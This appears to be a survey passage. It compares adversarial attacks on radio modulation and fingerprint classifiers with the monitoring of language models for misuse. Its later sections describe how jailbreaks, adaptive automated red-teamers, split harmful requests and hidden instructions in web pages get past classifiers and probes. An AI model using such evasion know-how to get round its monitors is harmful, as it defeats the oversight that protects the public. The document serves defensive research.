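Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. The Arizona study tested an autoencoder trained to remove noise. It restored accuracy at high SNR to about 50% under a one-step attack of size 0.001, but only to about 10% under larger attacks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, presented a stronger denoiser. They train it by mixing a clean signal $x$ with Gaussian noise $n$:

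$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,n$$

The mixture $x_t$ is pure noise at $t=0$ and the clean signal $x$ at $t=1$. The network learns to predict $x$ from $x_t$ and $t$. In use, it receives the suspect signal, with no noise added, and a start time that sets the assumed noise level. A lower start time means heavier cleaning. An ordinary classifier then identifies the modulation of the cleaned signal.

The tests covered 24 modulations from the 2018 RadioML dataset at 10 dB. The table gives accuracy under three attacks with a budget of 0.1 per value. MIM is an iterated attack that uses momentum to make its perturbations transfer better between networks, and AutoAttack is a set of four attacks.

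| Start time | No attack | PGD | MIM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% |
| 0.75 | 43.6% | 42.9% | 41.7% | 36.3% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 34.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 29.5% | 49.3% |

Liu and colleagues recommend 0.85. At that setting, accuracy without an attack was 70%, compared with about 63.5% for adversarial training, and accuracy under PGD was at least a fifth higher than with adversarial training. Training took 1.21 hours on a GPU, while adversarial training took 14.68 hours.

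They do not say whether they computed the attacks through the denoiser or only on the classifier behind it, but the results suggest they used only the classifier. At a start time of 0.70, the system was slightly more accurate under PGD and MIM than with no attack. The differences are small enough to be chance, but an attacker who used the whole system's gradients should have reduced accuracy substantially. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD at 0.85 and 0.90, although it includes improved versions of PGD and should normally be stronger. This makes sense if its perturbations only just fooled the bare classifier, since light denoising would then undo them. MIM, which was designed to transfer between models, was the most effective of the three at 0.85 and 0.90, as we would expect if the attacked network and the tested system were different.

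The denoiser is an ordinary network that runs once, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. Until someone tests that attack, the 42.3% is best read as the accuracy against an attacker who does not know about the denoiser.

Purification may make unknown signals harder to reject. The denoiser learns to move any input towards the clean signals it has seen, so it could make an unknown modulation look more like a known one. A designer could use the size of the correction as a rejection score, much like the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. Liu and colleagues had no unknown classes and did not test either possibility.

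### Choosing what the classifier sees

Several of the fingerprinting systems above transform the input first so that the network cannot rely on the channel instead of the hardware. This prevents some easy imitations, but an attacker can still copy the hardware flaws themselves. The phase derivative resisted that attack best, though the attacker did not know it was being used.

*Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) studies input choice with the roles reversed. The eavesdropper is in the position of an open-set system's designer, running a classifier to learn whether a trusted device is transmitting while the transmitters alter their signals to fool it.

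The eavesdropper converts each 256-sample WiFi preamble into a spectrogram with 50 frequency bins and 12 time steps. Yuan and Sahay found that the perturbations fell mainly in the high or low frequencies, depending on how they limited the attack's size, while the classifier relied mostly on the middle frequencies. They also proved that a perturbation far enough from the middle band barely changes the spectrogram there.

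The experiment used recordings of 30 WiFi transmitters, 5 trusted and 25 untrusted, with the final tests on a different day from training. Without an attack, the eavesdropper was 88% accurate and rejected 86% of signals from ten untrusted transmitters it had never seen. Under PGD perturbations, the accuracy of an eavesdropper that classified raw samples fell to about 20%. The accuracy of one that classified spectrograms fell to about 60% when it shared the intended receiver's network design, and stayed near 80% when it used a different one. Adversarial training did up to 40 points worse against strong perturbations. One adversarially trained network became more accurate as the attack got stronger, which Yuan and Sahay attribute to overfitting to the attacks used in training.

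The transmitters computed their perturbations on the intended receiver's network, which takes raw samples. Yuan and Sahay limit their claim to transmitters that do not know about the spectrogram. Their proof assumes that the perturbation stays out of the middle band, but a transmitter that knew about the defence could put the perturbation there. The proof also works best when the perturbation is at least 21 frequency bins away from the middle band. With only 50 bins, a gap of 21 on each side would leave 8 for the middle band.

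The eavesdropper trained on 15 of the untrusted transmitters, so it uses the known-outsiders approach to rejection. The 86% for unseen transmitters is an open-set result, but those senders made no attempt to hide.

### Measures around the classifier

A system does not have to act on every decision its classifier makes. The attack experiments in the earlier sections did not include the measures below, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on calculations from those experiments' results.

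The Arizona study measured how much it helps to keep the network secret, using a network that tells WiFi, LTE and 5G signals apart with about 91% accuracy when not attacked. Under a one-step attack 12 dB below the signal, accuracy fell to 12.8% if the attacker had the network itself and 19.7% if the attacker had trained the same design from a different random start. It was 48.4% if the attacker had used a different kind of network, where guessing would give 33%. Hiding the weights therefore helps little if the design is public. Hiding the design as well helps more, but the network still misclassified about half the signals.

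**Limiting attempts and feedback.** The attack that learned from "accept" and "reject" replies needed 25,600 of them, so withholding replies or limiting failed attempts would stop it. Neither measure stops an intruder who trains on a substitute network and sends a finished forgery, and an intruder can still get in by chance before reaching the limit. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, an intruder gets in within five attempts 41% of the time. Requiring several packets to pass is safer. If the system requires four passes out of five and rejects 5% of genuine packets, a genuine device gets in 98% of the time and the intruder about once in 2,000 tries, provided the packets are independent. They often won't be, because a forgery that resembles the target resembles it in every packet.

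If devices are blocked after too many failed attempts, an opponent can get a legitimate device locked out by failing repeatedly under its identity. A delay is therefore safer than a permanent block.

Using several receivers can make a classifier harder to fool, because a signal reaches each one by a different path and through different hardware. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks* found that a perturbation built for one receiver failed at another. If three receivers made independent errors, a majority vote would raise the detection rate from 90% for a single receiver to about 97% and cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

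Extra receivers help less against attackers who prepare for them. Dong and colleagues mention a broadcast attack that computes a single perturbation for several receivers at once. Extra receivers also do little against a transmitter that has copied the target's hardware flaws, since it sends those flaws in every direction. An intruder with the same model of radio as a registered device would resemble that device at all three receivers.

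If a device can also prove that it holds a secret key, the classifier does not have to recognize its radio fingerprint perfectly. When the protocol includes a fresh random challenge, a replayed recording fails however faithful it is. The fingerprint then protects against a stolen key, because the thief also has to imitate the device's hardware.

Combining fingerprinting with cryptographic authentication also makes false alarms less harmful, because an unfamiliar fingerprint can trigger another key check instead of a refusal. The operator can therefore set a stricter threshold. An opponent who makes a known device look unknown can delay it briefly but cannot shut it out this way. Devices too weak to run cryptography are a main reason for fingerprinting, but they do not get this protection. Spectrum monitoring does not get it either, because the senders that operators most want to identify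 have no reason to prove who they are.

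## What carries over to monitoring AI systems for misuse

Companies that run large language models face a problem much like the spectrum monitor's, because they have to judge requests from people they cannot see. Most users want ordinary help, but a few want help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and some of those use a jailbreak, a disguised request meant to get past the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is analogous to a radio intruder's forged signal, but radio experiments are not evidence about language models, so each lesson from radio needs separate support from tests of misuse monitors.

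### Classifiers, probes and account review

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around that training, so providers also run separate monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One classifier reads the user's prompt and another checks the response as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic, the system increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

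Some jailbreaks got past this system because the prompt and the response each looked harmless alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. They then cut its cost with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. For each token (a word or part of a word) with activations $\psi_t$, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

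$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W^\top\psi_t+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a medium-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.

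In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model. The system then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two raw scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. Anthropic ran the system for a month alongside production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

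The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
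| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%. But the first system in the table refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is the lower cost.

Google DeepMind also uses probes, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe classifies a prompt if its score is very high or very low, and otherwise a language model does. The best combination of the two had a slightly lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

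Reflection AI built a probe whose score for each token also depends on earlier messages. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. The researchers set both detectors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. The probe ran on one extra processor and slowed the guarded model's output by 0.6%.

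Other layers work on accounts and stored conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers on text and activations, and offline detection for GPT-6 Astra, released that September. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses more requests and the monitors use more context. Anthropic also uses offline monitoring and access controls, and it requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither company gives a detection rate for these layers, so the evidence below concerns classifiers and probes.

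### Harm unlike the training examples

A misuse classifier gives every conversation a score, including conversations unlike anything in its training data. A low harm score can therefore mean either that the conversation is harmless or that the training data didn't include this kind of harm. Closed-set radio classifiers have the same fault when they assign an unknown signal to a known class with high confidence.

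In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training their own monitors on a restricted set of examples. They held back seven kinds of failure, including jailbroken answers, insecure code, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. Only the jailbreaks are clearly misuse, since the others are mostly faults of the model.

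They then added two scores for unfamiliarity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text, much as reconstruction error measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds a signal. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations $h$ lie from those of safe conversations, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

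This method resembles the radio rules that reject a signal far from a class centre, but it treats all safe conversations as one cluster. Feng and colleagues added each unfamiliarity score to the classifier's score, using a weight they chose without looking at the held-back failures. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column shows false alarms on harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

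| Monitor | Familiar failures detected | Jailbreaks detected | Average over seven unseen failures | False alarms on Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90.8% | 46.3% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 61.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 64.7% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 70.0% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

How well a monitor detects familiar failures poorly predicts how well it detects unseen ones, just as accuracy on known modulations poorly predicted how well a classifier rejected unknown ones. The unfamiliarity scores helped considerably with jailbreaks but hardly at all with insecure code, where every version detected less than 2% of cases.

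The Swahili column shows a limit of the analogy. An unknown transmitter is a reason for an access-control system to refuse, but an unfamiliar request to a language model is usually harmless. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, false alarms fell from 98.4% to 7.6% with no loss of average detection. A provider can correct what the detector treats as familiar with a few examples, which suggests that someone could also corrupt it with a few bad ones, as with radio systems that update themselves. Feng and colleagues did not test that, or jailbreaks built to look familiar to these detectors.

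Open-set recognition can also help detect new ways of attacking. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a stream of jailbreak prompts comes from one of the known sources. An ordinary change detector raises an alarm even when the stream switches from one known source to another. The paper compares two methods, which detected 64.8% and 45.8% of unseen sources. The second method uses only recent prompts, so an old source soon stops affecting its results. Either method would warn a provider that its training data need updating, but neither determines whether to block a particular request.

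### Real users and curated test prompts

In radio, changing the day or the receiver mostly made systems reject more legitimate devices. Misuse monitors similarly raise more false alarms when they move from curated test prompts to real users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors on four open models with twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 curated prompts, then measured false alarms on prompts from real users.

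The table gives their results for a linear probe. "Reset" means that they chose the threshold again using real users' prompts.

| Guarded model | AUROC | False alarms on real users, curated threshold | Detection, curated threshold | Detection, reset to 5% false alarms | Detection, reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
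| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Bringing the false-alarm rate back down to 5% reduced detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector that uses the model's internals averaged more than 41.6% detection, although one had a mean AUROC of 0.962. Part of the gap arises because some of the probe's harmless training examples also came from the curated collection, which made that collection's prompts look unusually safe to the probe.

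A high AUROC can hide poor detection at a particular threshold. On Llama-3, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on a family of jailbreaks but caught 0.2% of them at the 5% false-alarm setting. On Llama-2, its detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. That family's scores fall in a narrow band just below the threshold, so a tiny change in the threshold can determine whether the detector catches few or all of them.

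Adding examples of a missed attack can help, as training on known outside transmitters did in radio. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the detector's 800 harmful reference examples with ones resembling the missed family, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of the target family, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A detector changed this way therefore needs retesting on all the other families.

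Kramár and colleagues studied another kind of shift, a change in the prompt's form. They trained on short prompts and tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens, multi-turn conversations, and disguised requests. The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
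| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

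The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by a million harmless tokens. The selected probe instead scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, reducing the miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The shift to multi-turn conversations remained a problem for every probe with a tolerable false-alarm rate.

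Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which shows how concern for ordinary users limits how strict a monitor can be. Anthropic made a different choice for Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block to catch more of the harmful ones near them. At launch, the margin covered almost everything in biology.

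Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a classifier retrained on more detailed rules had cut biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use biology (work with both beneficial and dangerous applications), but gives no detection rate. If the claim holds, the improvement is more like training a radio classifier on more recording days than like loosening its threshold.

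### Mostly false alarms

When only one packet in a thousand comes from an intruder, most of a radio monitor's alarms are false, and serious misuse of a language model is probably rarer than that. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the F1 score because misuse is common in a benchmark and rare in practice. It instead reports the detection rate with the false alarm rate held below 10%. That is a sensible measure, but a 10% limit would still let a provider flag up to 100,000 of every million harmless conversations.

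Even the production system of Cunningham and colleagues would raise mostly false alarms under plausible assumptions. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. If 100 of the million were real misuse and the system caught 90 of them, the other 410 alarms (82%) would be false. At Alfano and colleagues' setting, a million harmless conversations could produce up to 50,000 alarms, though ordinary traffic should trigger fewer because their harmless examples were deliberately difficult.

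Providers make false alarms less disruptive to users. In a cascade, the first alarm only triggers a second look by a better classifier. With Fable 5, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, so a user with an innocent question still gets an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Switches may therefore have occurred in several percent of sessions, a rate that would be hard to defend if each one were a flat refusal. Radio systems can similarly ask an unfamiliar device for another key check instead of rejecting it immediately.

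### What a refusal gives away

Attackers on language models can learn much faster than the radio impostor that trained on "accept" and "reject" replies, probably because a model replies with full text instead of one bit. Alfano and colleagues built an automated red-teamer, a model that tests another model by attacking it and adapting to its responses. It obtained harmful help with half of 100 test objectives within 30 queries each, and with 84% within 256.

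A radio receiver can reject a signal without telling the sender, but an AI provider cannot easily hide a rejection, because a misuser sees at once whether the answer is useful. Anthropic also tells Fable 5 users when it has blocked a request. Hiding this would leave honest users with worse answers and no explanation, and because most alarms are false, most of the people affected would be honest users.

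The provider can also limit what an attacker learns from repeated attempts, because those attempts pass through its own systems. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests that the system has already refused, and for sudden changes in a session's apparent topic. This is similar to counting failed attempts per device in radio, and it has the same weakness, since an attacker can spread attempts across many accounts just as a radio attacker can change its address.

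### Attackers who know the monitor

The image and radio studies showed that a defence's results mean little until someone who knows the defence has tried to beat it. Several tests of misuse monitors fall short of that standard:

- Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks and excluded attackers who adapt to the detector. They note earlier work in which attackers who knew about such detectors evaded them.
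- Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that outside testers had adapted to Reflection AI's model. Counting every attack the probe flagged as blocked, the share that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. A replayed attack cannot respond to the probe, so this resembles a test with perturbations transferred from another network.
- Kramár and colleagues call one of their test sets "adaptive red teaming", but the final version came from a single rewriting of each request, without feedback from the probe. They say plainly that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of truly adaptive attacks.

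Anthropic's human red-teaming was a stricter test because people attacked the running system and could change their approach after each failure. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious jailbreak in the final system. None of their methods got the model to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

One success is too few for a firm conclusion. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Results also depend on the attackers' skill. Participants in the paid programme for an earlier version found no jailbreak that made the model answer every question as fully as an unprotected model would, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

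Another Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger weakness. An automated attack that needs no access to a classifier's internals got past the company's deployed biology classifiers 92% to 100% of the time on three protected models. The test used only 25 harmful prompts, and the classifiers may not be the exact version used in the red-teaming. Still, a thousand hours of human red-teaming had not shown what a well-equipped attacker could do.

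Fixing a reported jailbreak is an even weaker kind of evidence. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. That rate does not measure resistance to new techniques. US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they are extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic's announcement includes no rates from those tests.

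*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (July 2025) noted that nobody had published a general evaluation of the main companies' in-house monitors. The companies have published far more since, but most figures for deployed systems still come from them.

### Keeping the answer useful

Someone misusing an AI system needs a useful answer, just as a radio impostor needs a readable message. If disguising a request made the answer much worse, a monitor could limit misuse just by forcing people to use heavy disguises. Early measurements suggested this could work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and then jailbroke them. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, and one jailbreak cut its accuracy from 74.2%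 to 32.3%, while another cut it to 49%.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions. On average, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost about 2% under the automated attack that evaded the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on jailbreaks making a strong model's answers worse.

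The constraint is therefore weaker than in radio, and it works differently. A stronger perturbation to a QAM16 signal causes more bit errors, however good the attacker's equipment is. Zhu and colleagues found that the automated attack's answers were no worse when the disguise fooled the classifier more thoroughly. The loss in answer quality also shrinks as the provider's model improves, because that model interprets the disguised request.

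Models still lose some performance on harder tasks. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on questions that need the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly need recall. In a preliminary test of a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question. A real attacker who doesn't know the right answers cannot always pick the best one, so the true losses may be somewhat larger.

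### Where the comparison fails

Radio researchers can set a verifiable limit on an attacker, such as a perturbation 20 dB below the signal. Text has no agreed measure of distance between messages. A paraphrase can change every word of a request and keep its meaning, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning. Without a distance measure, researchers can't set a perturbation limit, guarantee a radius with randomised smoothing, or directly apply Tramèr's theorem on detectors.

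Evaluators of misuse monitors measure attacks by the hours and attempts they take and the consequences they have, rather than by a perturbation budget in decibels. In a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Unlike a perturbation budget, the first score can change over time. A jailbreak that led a model to a famous software flaw before anyone else knew of it would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner now finds the flaw.

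Text also carries nothing like a hardware fingerprint. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with their owner's permission, may type exactly the same request as a criminal, and no improvement to a text classifier can then tell them apart. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 distinguish the two by who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and the model is supposed to block both until the company can check. Anthropic's programme for life scientists gives verified professionals more permissive safeguards, much as a radio network can be less strict about an unfamiliar fingerprint when the device holds a secret key.

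An impostor radio sends its hardware flaws in every packet, but a user of an AI system can split a harmful project into requests that are each harmless on their own. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 conversations that includes such projects, along with cases where a web page or email hides instructions for the model. Monitors that judged what the model was doing separated harmful from harmless conversations well, with AUROCs of 0.95 for split requests and 0.99 for hidden instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the text scored 0.52 on hidden instructions, about the same as guessing. On split requests, all the monitors were poor at timing the first alarm, which should come after the first harmful step but before the goal is complete, while harm such as data theft can still be prevented.

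The provider has some advantages that a radio operator lacks. It sees the incoming request, its own model's activations and the response, and it can review an account's history. It can also change the monitor for everyone at once. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted the model because of the Amazon report, and Anthropic suspended it. By July 1 the model was back with the new classifier in front of every user. A provider can also reuse past attacks to test new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

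Central control also makes successful attacks easier to reuse. A radio perturbation built for one receiver often fails at another, but all users of a language model face the same monitor. A jailbreak that works for one person will usually work for anyone who learns of it, until the provider finds out and updates the classifier.
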